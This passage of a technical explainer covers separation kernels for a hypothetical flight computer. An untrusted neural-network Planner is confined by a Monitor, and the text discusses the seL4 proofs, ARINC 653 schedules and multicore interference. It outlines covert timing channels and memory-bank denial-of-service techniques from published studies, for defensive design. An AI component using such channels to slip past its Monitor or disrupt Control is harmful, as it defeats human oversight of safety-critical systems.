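SWAP can't pass this check because it has to read BLACK's save area to reload the register. The table shows that the operation is harmless, but the analysis is syntactic and uses only the variables' colours, not their values, so it can't establish that the switch gives RED no information.

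Analysts could avoid the problem by checking a high-level specification in which each partition has its own registers, so that SWAP has nothing to copy and the check is trivial. They would then also have to prove that the kernel's code correctly implements the specification on the real machine, which has only one set of registers. This second proof is where nearly all the difficult work is, and in practice people skipped it. The developers of KSOS, the secure operating system with the trusted processes, gave only "illustrative" proofs of its implementation.

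Rushby also objected that the analysis couldn't deal with interrupts or changes in the flow of control. A separation kernel like the SUE does little besides pass on interrupts and switch between partitions, so the analysis would leave out most of what the kernel does.

### Noninterference and the Monitor

Noninterference, the standard definition of secrecy, comes from Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, restates it in terms of deleting instructions. Take any sequence of instructions w, run it, and record what program v can see at the end. Then delete all of program u's instructions from w and run the rest. If u may not affect v, the two views must be identical:

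```
view of v after running w  =  view of v after running w without u's instructions
```

On the flight computer, deleting everything Maintenance did during a flight should not change what Control sees.

Like a multilevel policy, however, this definition can't express the rule that the Planner may affect Control only through the Monitor.

Haigh and Young, and later Rushby, developed intransitive noninterference for cases like this. It deletes an instruction only if the instruction had no permitted route to the observer. Suppose the Planner makes proposal 1, the Monitor runs, the Planner makes proposal 2, and then someone looks at Control's state. Proposal 1 may have affected Control, because the Monitor ran after it and could have passed it on. Proposal 2 must have no effect on Control, because the Monitor hasn't run since, so deleting it must leave Control's view unchanged.

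"Unwinding" lemmas reduce a proof about every possible sequence of steps to conditions on single steps. According to the survey *Formalization of security* (2026), Rushby checked the lemmas for the intransitive form with EHDM, an early theorem prover.

Intransitive noninterference shows only that the Planner's influence passes through the Monitor. A Monitor that approved everything would satisfy it perfectly.

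Di Vito thought strict noninterference too strong for avionics, where partitions are meant to communicate, and worried that a version with exemptions might allow too much. Di Vito's model instead compares the shared computer with an equivalent federated system and rules out any behaviour that the programs could produce only because they share a processor. The model is close to Rushby's Gold Standard from the same period, written in a form that a theorem prover can check. It covers memory and other resources but not time.

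### The Greve–Wilding–Vanfleet property

Engineers at Rockwell Collins wanted a definition of separation that they could prove a kernel met and that application developers could then use in their own proofs. *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy* (Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet, 2003) proposed one that covers permitted channels directly, so the prover doesn't have to cut them. It is usually called GWV, from the initials of the three surnames.

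The model divides memory into segments and assigns them to partitions. For each segment g, the policy lists the segments that may directly affect it. GWV compares two states of the machine, s and t, before and after one step:

```
Let D = the segments that may affect g
        and also belong to the running partition.

If s and t have the same running partition,
   the same contents in every segment of D,
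   and the same contents in g,
then after one step they still have the same contents in g.
```

The two states can differ in every other way, and the differences must not matter to g.

Suppose g is part of Control's private memory and the Planner is running. None of the Planner's segments may affect g, so D is empty and the new contents of g can depend only on its old contents. Greve and Wilding call this case "exfiltration" because this restriction stops the running partition from sending data where the policy doesn't allow.

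GWV also implies "infiltration", meaning that the running partition's memory cannot pick up data that belongs only to other partitions. A third consequence is "mediation", meaning that the effect on any segment depends only on the segment's old contents and the running partition's data. Greve and Wilding proved all three with the ACL2 theorem prover.

Greve and Wilding also proved that a simple firewall works, to show that developers could use the GWV property. In their example, partition b must never contain sensitive data. Only the firewall partition can write into b from outside, and only into one segment, the outbox. They assume that the firewall never puts sensitive data in the outbox, and that a machine containing no sensitive data can't create any. From these assumptions and GWV, they proved that b stays free of sensitive data however long the system runs. ACL2 checks the proof in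 seconds.

The Monitor resembles this firewall, and its developers could reuse the part of the argument showing that the firewall is the only way in. They couldn't reuse the assumption that a program never creates sensitive data from data that isn't sensitive, because a program can compute a dangerous flight path from good data. The proof would therefore also need to cover what Control does with approved proposals.

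GWV assumes that the policy and the assignment of memory never change, which suits an aircraft better than an office computer. The property as stated also doesn't restrict how the kernel chooses which partition runs next. A kernel could satisfy it and still let one partition signal to another by changing the order in which they run, unless the prover also treats the kernel's record of which partition is running as protected memory. Like Rushby's conditions, GWV doesn't cover how long a step takes.

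### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 has the most extensive set of proofs of any kernel that engineers could put in a product today. They form several layers:

- **Functional correctness:** the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. This excludes buffer overflows and many other common bugs.
- **Binary correctness:** the compiled code has the same behaviour as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
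- **Security:** a program can't change data without authorisation (integrity), learn information without authorisation (confidentiality) or interfere with other programs' access to resources (availability).
- **System initialisation:** a start-up program gives each component exactly the capabilities that a written description lists.

The security layer is necessary because a kernel can perfectly implement a specification that allows information leaks. For example, researchers have found covert channels in the messaging services that ARINC 653 specifies.

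The original proof of functional correctness, finished in 2009, took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The proofs now total well over a million lines. Slides from the Australian research organisation NICTA (2013) later announced a confidentiality result, a theorem of intransitive noninterference for the kernel's C code. That version required engineers to disable DMA and the delivery of device interrupts. The SUE also banned DMA, but handling interrupts was one of its main functions.

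Each proof applies to a particular processor and set of build options. The table combines seL4's list of verified configurations with Proofcraft's announcements, as of late 2026. A dash means neither source lists a finished proof.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | – | – |
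| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes (August 2026) |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes, without the "fast path" for messages | – | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Yes (June 2026) | – | – |
| Several cores | – | – | – |

The 64-bit Arm result matters most for new equipment, because that configuration also supports virtual machines and floating-point arithmetic. The list also shows binary correctness and verified initialisation for 32-bit Arm, but work on verifying initialisation for 64-bit Arm has only started.

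An engineer can't combine results from different rows. A flight computer with MCS scheduling, proved confidentiality and several cores would need a proof for exactly that combination, and none exists. For several cores, the seL4 project is working on a "multikernel", which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. seL4's *Development Roadmap* gives the third quarter of 2028 as the expected completion date for this work.

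The confidentiality proof also requires a schedule that gives fixed time slots to groups of threads, called scheduling domains. The proof covers separation between domains but not between threads in the same domain, so the designers would have to put the Planner and Control in different domains. Until 2026, designers also had to compile a single schedule into the kernel for the lifetime of the system. Proofcraft has since implemented and verified a way to load several schedules, which is available in seL4 15.0.0. A system can now use long time slots while its virtual machines start and shorter ones afterward.

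Of the two completed options, 64-bit Arm on one core with fixed time slots looks better for the flight computer than RISC-V with MCS. The computer's main requirement is that the Planner can't alter Control's memory, and the Arm configuration has a finished integrity proof. Fixed slots are also normal in avionics.

The project's record suggests that the proofs work. It reports no functional correctness defects since 2009 in the verified code, which is about 10,000 lines long. However, it has found small defects, even in verified configurations, in every kind of code or assumption that the proofs don't cover, including boot code and assumptions about the hardware and compiler.

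### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a list of what could still go wrong. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, along with the management of the caches and of the TLB, a small memory that stores recent address translations. They start from a kernel that has already loaded correctly, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code. People have reviewed all this code by hand.

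The proofs cover how the kernel uses virtual memory to separate programs. But virtual memory can also affect how the kernel reads its own data, and the developers had to list the necessary conditions for that themselves. The theorem prover can't detect a missing condition.

DMA devices must be absent or well behaved, for the same reason that the SUE's designers banned them. An ordinary driver can be untrusted, but a driver for a DMA device needs verification too. This would affect the Planner if its neural network ran on an accelerator that used DMA.

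The proof also assumes that the hardware works as specified. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory can invalidate all of the proof's conclusions. Aviation guidance calls for robust partitioning to survive hardware failures, so an aircraft maker needs evidence beyond the software proof that it will.

The confidentiality proof can't rule out leaks through timing, because it is based on processor specifications that by design omit how long instructions take. For example, one program can fill a cache, and another can detect this by measuring how much its own memory accesses slow down.

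Closing some of this gap may require new hardware. *fence.t.s* (2024) describes a processor instruction that clears such leftover state when the kernel switches programs. The researchers ran seL4 on an open-source core, the OpenC910, with one program trying to signal to another through the processor's caches and similar components. The instruction closed every timing channel they measured within the core, while seL4 divided up the larger second-level cache by other means. This is good experimental evidence but not a proof, and it applies to a modified processor.

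Meeting deadlines is a separate problem, and seL4 has better evidence there. Heiser describes an analysis that puts an upper limit on how long the kernel's operations can take. The analysis covered older Arm processors and became outdated when Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. Researchers recently redid it for open-source RISC-V cores.

### Proofs that include the hardware details

Other researchers have proved separation for simpler systems. The survey *Formalization of security* lists a proof of information-flow security for a simple separation kernel on 32-bit Arm. It also describes a proof that certain executions leak nothing to an attacker in another partition, even if the attacker controls the scheduler and chooses which data the cache discards.

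*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports the biggest recent advance, the verification of xv6. This is a small Unix-like kernel used to teach operating systems, not a separation kernel. The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and a detailed model of a RISC-V computer. It covers the boot code, assembly code, TLB, interrupts, DMA and eight cores running at once, most of which the seL4 proofs assume or exclude. The seL4 project had described combining all of these in one framework as a significant scientific challenge.

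AI agents wrote most of the proof, although Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned it in detail and helped design the specifications. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days, including building the framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model that the proof relied on. The RISC-V bug shows why hardware assumptions also need checking, since a proof can be valid for a model that is wrong.

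The flight computer couldn't use xv6 in place of a separation kernel. The proof shows that an untrusted program can't corrupt the kernel, but it doesn't establish noninterference, so one program might still learn another's data. It also doesn't show that any program keeps making progress. A kernel that stopped forever without producing a wrong output would satisfy the theorem but leave Control unable to fly the aircraft. But this kind of proof now takes so much less effort that proving seL4's remaining assumptions about boot code, assembly and DMA looks feasible.

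## Dividing memory, processor time and messages under ARINC 653

Before a kernel can separate partitions, engineers have to specify each partition's memory, the times when it runs and the ports it may use. In avionics they usually do this using ARINC 653, first published in 1997. The standard defines the configuration tables that engineers fill in and the services that programs can request from the operating system. In a report for the FAA, *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems*, Krodel and Romanski (2007) note that one computer's configuration may run to several thousand lines.

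A partition contains one or more processes. In ARINC 653, a process is a single thread of execution, and the processes in a partition share its memory. The operating system therefore schedules at two levels, choosing a partition and then a process within it.

### Memory areas and devices

The processor's memory management unit (MMU) enforces the memory areas. On every read or write, the MMU checks the address against a table the kernel has set up for the running partition. If the table doesn't permit the access, the hardware stops the instruction and hands control to the kernel. Applications can't change the table because they run in the processor's user mode.

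The table can also restrict what a partition does with its own memory. The Planner has to execute its code and read the network's weights, but it does not need to overwrite either. If the table forbids writes to both, a bug that causes such a write triggers an immediate error instead of damaging the network unnoticed.

Krodel (2004), in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, recommends that nothing change the tables once the applications have started. The software that generates the tables also needs assurance evidence, because one wrong entry can give one partition access to another's memory. Krodel suggests using a separate tool to check the finished tables for overlapping areas and wrong permissions.

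Many operating systems build their address translation tables when the computer starts, and some rebuild them while applications are running. In *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS*, Cheptsov and Khoroshilov (2023) generate these tables when the software is built. Some processors can hold only a few address translations at a time, and a general-purpose operating system loads missing ones on demand. Each load takes microseconds or more, and its timing is hard to predict. Their method gives each partition a fixed list of translations, which the kernel loads in one batch when it switches partitions.

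The smallest processor considered has room for 16 translations. Code and data for the kernel and one partition take up at least four, leaving at most 12 for stacks, devices and everything else. Some memory layouts won't fit, and many vendors consider that too risky. But engineers find out at build time if a layout doesn't fit, and memory access takes a predictable time in flight.

On most modern processors, as on the PDP-11, the memory hardware can also protect devices. The actuators' registers appear only in Control's table. Two partitions can safely read the same sensor register, but a device that accepts commands needs a single owner. In Rushby's account, the Clementine spacecraft was lost after a software fault put garbage on an unsupervised bus and a device executed it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. When partitions have to share a device such as a disk, they send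 requests to a device management partition that owns it. Engineers have to trust this partition to keep its clients apart.

Engineers also have to decide where the device's driver runs. A driver entirely inside a partition can only poll, checking for new data during its own slots. A driver in the kernel responds faster but may take time from partitions that don't use the device. Krodel adds that keeping drivers out of the kernel makes new hardware cheaper to introduce, because the kernel doesn't need approval again.

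### The flight computer's schedule

An ARINC 653 schedule is a fixed list of slots that repeats after a period called the major frame. The hypothetical flight computer has one core and a major frame of 40 ms. Its figures ignore the time the kernel needs to switch partitions.

| Slot (ms) | Partition | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Monitor | A |
| 2–6 | Control | A |
| 6–14 | Maintenance | D |
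| 14–20 | Planner | No assurance claimed |
| 20–22 | Monitor | A |
| 22–26 | Control | A |
| 26–36 | Planner | No assurance claimed |
| 36–40 | Spare | – |

Control's two slots start 20 ms apart, so it can update the actuators steadily, 50 times a second. Each slot follows a Monitor slot, so Control gets a newly approved proposal without delay. The Planner has slots of 6 ms and 10 ms, a total of 16 ms per frame.

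Suppose one run of the neural network, called an inference, needs 24 ms of processor time and begins at 14 ms. It needs more than one frame:

| Planner runs (ms) | Processor time used | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14–20 | 6 ms | 18 ms |
| 26–36 | 10 ms | 8 ms |
| 54–60 | 6 ms | 2 ms |
| 66–68 | 2 ms | 0 ms |

The inference ends at 68 ms, and the Monitor can read the proposal when it next runs, at 80 ms.

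If a difficult case needed 33 ms of processor time, the inference would end at 95 ms, and the proposal would wait for the Monitor's slot at 100 ms. Control would still start at 42, 62, 82 and 102 ms and get its full 4 ms each time. Even a Planner stuck in an endless loop gets only 16 ms per frame, so an overrun takes no time from Control.

The kernel enforces the slots with a timer that applications can't access, since an application that could adjust it could give itself more time. Timers that depend on a program's cooperation protect less well. According to Rushby, a design fault on the Magellan spacecraft left a program in a loop that only reset the watchdog timer, which was meant to detect stuck programs.

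Devices can still take time from a slot. If one of Maintenance's devices sends an interrupt while Control is running, the kernel uses some of Control's time to record it. Engineers can add a margin for the expected number of interrupts, but a broken device may send them constantly. ARINC 653 recommends polling devices instead of using interrupts. Where a device must use interrupts, Rushby would have the hardware hold them back until the slot of the partition that owns the device.

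### Resuming a partition or restarting it

When the Planner's slot ends at 20 ms, the kernel saves the processor's registers. At 26 ms it restores them, and the Planner continues where it stopped. Rushby calls this the restoration model. In the alternative, the restart model, a partition finishes its work in every slot and begins the next from a standard starting point. This takes the kernel less time because it doesn't have to save the registers.

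Restarting might suit the Monitor if its checks always finish within 2 ms. It wouldn't suit the Planner, whose longest slot is 10 ms, because a 24 ms inference would restart in every slot and never finish. The Planner's developers would have to split the calculation into pieces that fit the slots and write their own code to store the intermediate results.

The kernel can save a little more time by leaving old values in some registers when a partition restarts. As with shared scratch memory, this is acceptable for safety but not for security.

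Both models require a complete list of the processor's registers, and processor manuals often have errors and omissions. A kernel's developers might overlook the register that controls floating-point rounding, for example. The Planner could then change the results of Control's calculations without touching Control's memory.

### Fixed slots or priorities

A fixed schedule wastes processor time. The processor sits idle during the spare 4 ms and any part of a slot that Control doesn't need, even when the Planner has work to do. Under priority-based scheduling, the processor always runs the highest-priority task that is ready. If the other partitions kept their present times and the Planner could also use the spare time, the 24 ms inference would end at 58 ms instead of 68 ms.

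The usual way to assign priorities is rate monotonic scheduling, in which tasks that repeat more often get higher priority. Every task is guaranteed to meet its deadline if together they need no more than about 69% of the processor (the natural logarithm of 2). Higher loads are possible for some combinations of rates, such as when each rate is a multiple of all the slower ones. The simplest version of the theorem behind this guarantee assumes that switching between tasks takes no time and that tasks share no resources.

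The theorem also relies on each task needing no more time than its developers declared, which nobody can assume about the Planner. Giving the Planner the lowest priority helps, but a low-priority task can hold a resource that a high-priority task needs, while medium-priority tasks keep the low-priority task from finishing. Rushby blames this problem, called priority inversion, for communication breakdowns between the 1997 Mars Pathfinder and its rover. The operating system had a remedy that the mission hadn't used.

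The kernel might also enforce quotas, for example by stopping a partition once it has used 20% of the processor time in a cycle. A faulty partition could then use its quota in many tiny bursts, and the switching might take more time from the others than the bursts themselves. Rushby suggests counting the time for each switch against the quota of the partition that causes it. Even then, a quota ensures only that Control gets enough time, not that it gets that time when it needs it.

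ARINC 653 gives each partition fixed time slots and schedules the processes within a partition by priority. Processes in the Control partition can compete for its slots, and a scheduling mistake there harms only Control. In 1999 Rushby also considered a fixed schedule that ran every partition a thousand times a second. A partition with 0.1 ms in every millisecond would seem to run continuously on a processor one-tenth as fast. Switching would have taken up all the time on ordinary processors, but developers of specialised ones expected it to take only 5% to 10%.

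The ordinary fixed schedule looks best for the flight computer. Scheduling by priority would gain the Planner 10 ms in this case, but an assessor could no longer read Control's running times directly from a table.

### Messages and their age

Partitions exchange messages through sampling ports and queuing ports. A sampling port holds one message, and each new message overwrites the last. Dubey, Karsai and Mahadevan explain in *A Component Model for Hard Real Time Systems* that reading a sampling port leaves the message in place, so the receiver can read it again. A queuing port keeps messages in order, and reading a message removes it from the queue.

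Sampling ports suit three of the flight computer's four channels: aircraft state, proposals and approved proposals. Only the latest message on each channel matters. A sampling port also prevents the Planner from flooding the Monitor. If the Planner sends a thousand proposals in one slot, the Monitor reads only the last.

Maintenance data suits a queuing port because every fault record may matter. But if Maintenance stops reading, the queue fills and Control has to discard records instead of waiting. The full queue also reveals to Control that Maintenance has stopped reading, a small information leak that the policy doesn't permit.

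The fixed schedule is another reason for partitions not to wait for each other's replies, since a reply can't arrive before the other partition's next slot. The sender writes its request to a port, continues running and checks for a reply later.

The Planner's first slot ends at 20 ms, just as a Monitor slot begins. If the Planner wrote proposals directly into memory that the Monitor could read, the timer might stop it halfway through a write, leaving a mixture of two messages in that memory. The kernel can prevent this by copying only complete messages. But the kernel usually runs without memory protection, so it has to check each message's length to avoid overwriting other memory.

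Sharing the memory directly is faster. Rushby accepts this if engineers verify the receiver assuming that the sender can write anything to the shared area whenever it runs. Each pair of partitions also needs its own area, or one sender could overwrite another's messages.

The receiver also needs the age of the data. When the Planner finishes at 68 ms, it has used aircraft state that Control sent no later than 6 ms, so the state is at least 62 ms old. A time stamp would show the age, but the receiver would still have to determine whether it matters. For example, an altitude reading that is one second old is much less useful during landing than in cruise.

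Rushby prefers the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's proposal for a temporal firewall, in which the sender states how long a value will stay accurate. For example, if engine oil temperature changes by at most 1% of its range per second and the sender guarantees accuracy to within 0.5%, the sender marks each reading as valid for 500 ms. The validity period is therefore set in the partition that has the most information about the sensor.

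### How the health monitor responds to errors

The health monitor is the operating system function that detects and responds to errors. It is separate from the flight computer's Monitor, which checks proposals. ARINC 653 handles errors at the level of a process, a partition or the module, meaning the whole computer. The flight computer's engineers might choose these responses:

| Level | Error | Response |
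|---|---|---|
| Process | The Planner's inference process misses its deadline | Log the error and restart the process |
| Partition | The Planner tries to write to Control's memory | Restart the Planner's partition, and shut it down if this keeps happening |
| Module | The kernel finds that its own data is corrupted | Reset the computer |

When the Planner divides by zero, the hardware reports the error to the kernel, which identifies the partition that was running and passes the error to that partition's handler. If the Planner has no suitable handler, the health monitor looks up the response in the configuration.

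The kernel should handle the Planner's errors during the Planner's own time. If an error occurs just before the Planner's slot ends at 20 ms, Krodel and Romanski would have the kernel postpone handling it until the Planner runs again at 26 ms. Otherwise the Planner could delay the Monitor by making errors at the end of its slot.

A badly chosen response to an error can break the separation. If a memory violation reset the whole computer, the Planner could stop Control by attempting one. Krodel and Romanski cite DO-255, an industry specification for shared avionics computers, which requires that handling errors in one partition not affect software in the others. The most severe response to an error confined to an untrusted partition should therefore be to shut down that partition.

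Krodel points out that if several partitions use a device directly, a restarting partition can't determine the device's state, which is another reason to give each device one owner. The health monitor responds only when something breaks a rule, so a dangerous flight path sent on time in the correct format causes no error.

### Software fault isolation and WebAssembly

Software can also enforce memory boundaries. In software fault isolation, a tool examines a program's machine code to determine which memory addresses it will use. Where the tool can't determine an address in advance, it inserts instructions that check the address just before the program uses it. Rushby cites a 1990s figure of 4% overhead for these checks.

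With software fault isolation, calls between programs take less processor time because the kernel doesn't have to switch partitions. But engineers have to analyse every program, or certify the tool that does it, whereas they assure the kernel and the MMU once for all the partitions.

Inserted checks may also miss hardware faults. Radiation could flip a bit in an address after the check, or in an address that the tool had already found safe. Rushby argues that this adds little risk. Suppose our program shares a computer with n others of similar size. Each has a probability p of being hit by radiation, and a hit causes a stray write into another program with probability q. The chance of a stray write from somewhere is about npq, but it lands on our program only about once in n times:

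```
Risk on a dedicated computer:  p
Risk on the shared computer:   p + (npq)/n = p(1 + q)
```

A memory management unit (MMU) checks every memory access as it happens, but a flipped bit in the MMU itself can repeatedly misdirect a partition's accesses. On the flight computer, hardware protection still makes more sense than software checks for the boundary between partitions, because it requires no analysis of the Planner's code. Software checks could add a second layer of protection inside the Planner's partition.

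WebAssembly, a portable instruction format originally for web browsers, offers checks of this kind. WebAssembly code runs inside a program called a runtime, which confines each memory access to the area the code may use. *Beyond Source Compatibility* (Zaeske, Siegl and colleagues, 2026) applies WebAssembly to a different problem, moving compiled applications between ARINC 653 operating systems.

ARINC 653 standardises the services a program calls in its source code but leaves some details to each operating system, including the size of certain integers and the order of fields in a record. A supplier therefore has to recompile an application for each operating system and may have to change the source code, which the aircraft maker may not have. Zaeske and colleagues fixed these details and wrote a layer that translates between the application's data layout and the operating system's. The same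 compiled partitions then ran on 64-bit x86 and Arm processors, using two independent runtimes.

They didn't try a second ARINC 653 operating system, and they haven't implemented every service. Their demonstration ran on Linux, which isn't yet accepted for safety-critical avionics. They also didn't measure the overhead, but they expect WebAssembly to use extra time and memory. On the flight computer, the extra time would come out of the Planner's own slots. If the checks lengthened the inference from 24 ms to 30 ms, it would end at 74 ms, still in time for the Monitor at 80 ms.

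Overhead measurements are available for a small open-source kernel called ucx-os. Lefebvre, Ould-Bachir and Gohring de Magalhaes (2026), in *Towards a Lightweight ARINC-653 Research Platform Based on a Nanokernel*, have begun adding ARINC 653 services to it because commercial systems don't let researchers study or change the kernel. They compared the adapted kernel's partitions with the original kernel's tasks:

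| | Adapted kernel | Original kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a partition or task | 7.90 ms | 6.51 ms |
| Running a test program | 20.43 ms | 20.50 ms |

Setting up a partition took about 1.4 ms longer, and the running time was practically the same. But the test program only requested its own identifier and ran in an emulator rather than on a real processor. The adapted kernel also has no time partitioning, ports between partitions or health monitoring yet. These results therefore measure the overhead of a first set of services and don't indicate the overhead of complete partitioning.

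### Why conformance isn't enough

The ucx-os work also shows how a kernel can offer ARINC 653 services without robust partitioning. Its partition-management services returned correct results in tests, although the kernel doesn't yet divide processor time between partitions. The memory tests compared the addresses of each partition's code and data with the intended ones. They show that the code and data were in the right place, but not that the hardware would stop a partition from writing elsewhere.

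Part 3 of ARINC 653 specifies conformance tests. According to Krodel and Romanski, these check that the services match the standard, behave correctly and handle bad requests properly. But the standard lets each operating system's developers decide how the partitioning behind the services works. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov list details it doesn't specify, including how to verify that partitions' memory is isolated and how long a memory access will take.

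Krodel gives an example of a failure that could occur even if every service worked perfectly. Four partitions each run for 25 ms in every 100 ms. The first three repeat small calculations that need little data, so most of the fourth partition's data stays in the processor's cache, the fast memory for recently used data. All four finish on time in testing. Then the third partition changes mode and uses a large amount of code and data, which pushes the fourth partition's data out of the cache. The fourth has to fetch it from slower memory and misses its deadline.

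The flight computer could fail in the same way. The Planner is the last partition to run before each Monitor slot, and a neural network's weights could easily fill the cache. If engineers timed the Monitor's checks while the Planner's partition was empty, those checks might take longer than 2 ms in flight, even though the Monitor would still get its whole slot.

Turning the cache off would make timing predictable but slow everything down. The kernel could instead empty the cache at every switch, but it would first have to write out any changes that haven't reached main memory, and the time this takes varies. If programs write every change to main memory immediately, one fast instruction can empty the cache, but the writes may be slower. Engineers can also test the Monitor with an empty cache and allow for the longer time. The problem is harder with several cores because partitions can disturb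 the cache while others are running.

Krodel and Romanski recommend assessing a kernel as if a partition contained code deliberately trying to defeat the partitioning. Assessors can start with "partitioning fails" and break it down into increasingly specific ways it could happen, until each one matches a requirement that prevents it. They then verify those requirements.

### Configuration errors and how they show

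A wrong entry in the configuration can defeat the partitioning. Some errors cause an immediate fault, but others don't show up in ordinary tests.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Two partitions can write to the same memory by mistake | Data changes without explanation. The MMU reports nothing because both partitions have permission. |
| A process's stack is too small | The MMU usually reports a violation under heavy load. A large overflow can skip the protected area at the end of the stack and silently damage other data in the partition. |
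| The Monitor's slot is too short | The Monitor misses deadlines, perhaps only with complicated proposals or an empty cache. |
| Control's slot comes just before the Monitor's instead of just after | Approved proposals reach Control late, and nothing reports an error. |
| A channel runs directly from the Planner to Control | Everything seems to work. Comparing the configuration with the policy architecture reveals the extra channel. |
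| A sampling port carries messages that must all arrive | Some messages disappear without an error. |
| A queuing port carries data of which only the latest matters | The receiver works through old messages and may fall further and further behind. |
| A device with direct memory access can reach outside its owner's area | Another partition's data changes, and the MMU may report nothing. |
| An error in the Planner resets the computer | Control stops whenever the Planner makes that error. Tests reveal this only if someone causes the error deliberately. |
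| The computer loads an old version of the configuration | Its behaviour doesn't match the file that engineers reviewed. Checking version numbers and checksums during loading catches this. |

Engineers usually write the configuration in a readable format such as XML, and a tool converts it into the tables the kernel uses. Krodel and Romanski advise either qualifying the tool, which means producing evidence that its output can be trusted, or verifying the output separately.

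## Multicore processors and AI accelerators

On a single core, an ARINC 653 schedule stops the Planner from taking Control's processor time because only one partition runs at any moment. On a multicore processor, the Planner can run on one core while Control runs on another. Control still gets its full 4 ms, but it may get less done in that time because the two cores share caches, an interconnect and memory. The Planner can therefore make Control finish late without using Control's time slots or accessing its memory.

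Aircraft makers can't easily avoid the problem by buying single-core processors. Wind River (2024), which sells avionics operating systems, notes that fast ones are becoming harder to find.

### Where the cores compete

Each core usually has a small private cache. Behind it are a larger cache and the main memory, which the cores share.

The cores compete for space in the shared cache and for its internal buffers. One buffer holds changed data waiting to go back to main memory. When it fills, the cache stops accepting requests from any core, even for data it already holds.

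*Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (Bechtel and Yun, 2019) describes an attack on a Raspberry Pi 3 in which three programs wrote to memory as fast as they could. A fourth program ran up to 346 times slower, even though it had its own core and its data fit in the shared cache. Giving each core its own part of the cache cut the fourth program's cache miss rate from 20% to 0.3%, but the program ran about as slowly as before.

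Caches are also divided into banks that work in parallel. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Manley and colleagues, 2024) reports that a program ran up to 8.7 times slower when other programs used the same bank, but didn't slow down when they used different banks.

Main memory has banks too, and each bank can have only one row of data open at a time. More data from the open row arrives quickly, but opening a different row takes roughly 45 to 65 nanoseconds. In the worst case, every request goes to the same bank and needs a new row, so the whole memory delivers one 64-byte block per row change. With a row change of 60 nanoseconds:

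```
Worst-case bandwidth = 64 bytes / 60 ns = about 1.07 GB/s
```

*Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on four computers. Nvidia's Jetson Orin AGX has a peak bandwidth of 204.8 GB/s, but it delivered only 1.04 GB/s when every request went to one memory bank. Newer memory is faster mainly because it has more banks, and the time to change rows has barely improved.

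A program can therefore slow others severely while using little bandwidth. On a Raspberry Pi 5, three programs writing to one bank slowed a fourth by a factor of 88 while using less than 440 MB/s. Programs that read from all the banks used the most bandwidth but slowed it the least.

Mamandipoor, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *SBA*, produced much larger slowdowns on Intel and AMD processors with unprivileged programs. Memory controllers save up writes and send them in batches, and reads from every core wait while a batch goes out. If all the writes need different rows of one bank, the batch takes far longer. On the Intel processor, waiting requests then backed up into the hardware that tracks requests from the cores. They spent about 33,800 cycles there on average, compared with 220 when the writes were spread over all the banks. Even requests for data already in the shared cache were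 delayed.

### Measured slowdowns

The table gives the worst slowdown for each processor and workload, compared with running the same program alone.

| Processor | Point of contention | Slowed program | Worst slowdown | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-A53 (Raspberry Pi 3) | Cache write buffer | Synthetic cache reader | 346× | Bechtel and Yun |
| Arm Cortex-A53 (Raspberry Pi 3) | Cache write buffer | Computer vision benchmark | 81× | Bechtel and Yun |
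| Arm Cortex-A72 (Raspberry Pi 4) | One cache bank | Synthetic cache reader | 8.7× | Sullivan and colleagues, 2024 |
| RISC-V C910 (BeagleV Ahead) | One cache bank | Synthetic cache reader | 3.5× | Sullivan and colleagues, 2024 |
| Arm Cortex-A76 (Raspberry Pi 5) | One memory bank | Synthetic memory reader | 88× | Sullivan and colleagues, 2026 |
| AMD EPYC 9354P | One memory bank | Language model generating text | 1,013× | Mamandipoor and colleagues |
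| AMD Ryzen 9 9900X | One memory bank | Synthetic memory reader | 4,824× | Mamandipoor and colleagues |

These figures come from programs written to cause interference, and none of the machines is a flight computer. But avionics projects have run into the same problem. *Applying MILS to multicore avionics systems* (Parkinson, 2016) cites FAA research on a dual-core PowerPC processor in which activity on one core severely slowed programs on the other. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (VanderLeest and Thompson, 2020) describes a customer's eight-core computer on which one cache-stressing program stalled the entire operating system until someone killed the program.

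A well-behaved Planner would probably do far less harm. The designers can't rely on that, though, because they have classed the Planner as untrusted.

A small Monitor has some protection because its data can mostly fit in a core's private cache. On the Raspberry Pi 3, benchmarks whose data mostly fitted there slowed by a factor of at most 5.4. A slowdown that large would still make a Monitor late if it normally needs half of its 2 ms slot, because anything above a factor of 2 would overrun the slot.

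The Planner can also be the target of an attack. The language model in the table took 90 seconds to finish its task alone and 7 hours under attack, and a compromised Maintenance program on another core could slow the Planner in the same way. The aircraft would lose a useful function but shouldn't be endangered, because Control has to fly safely without the Planner's proposals anyway.

### What AMC 20-193 and AC 20-193 ask for

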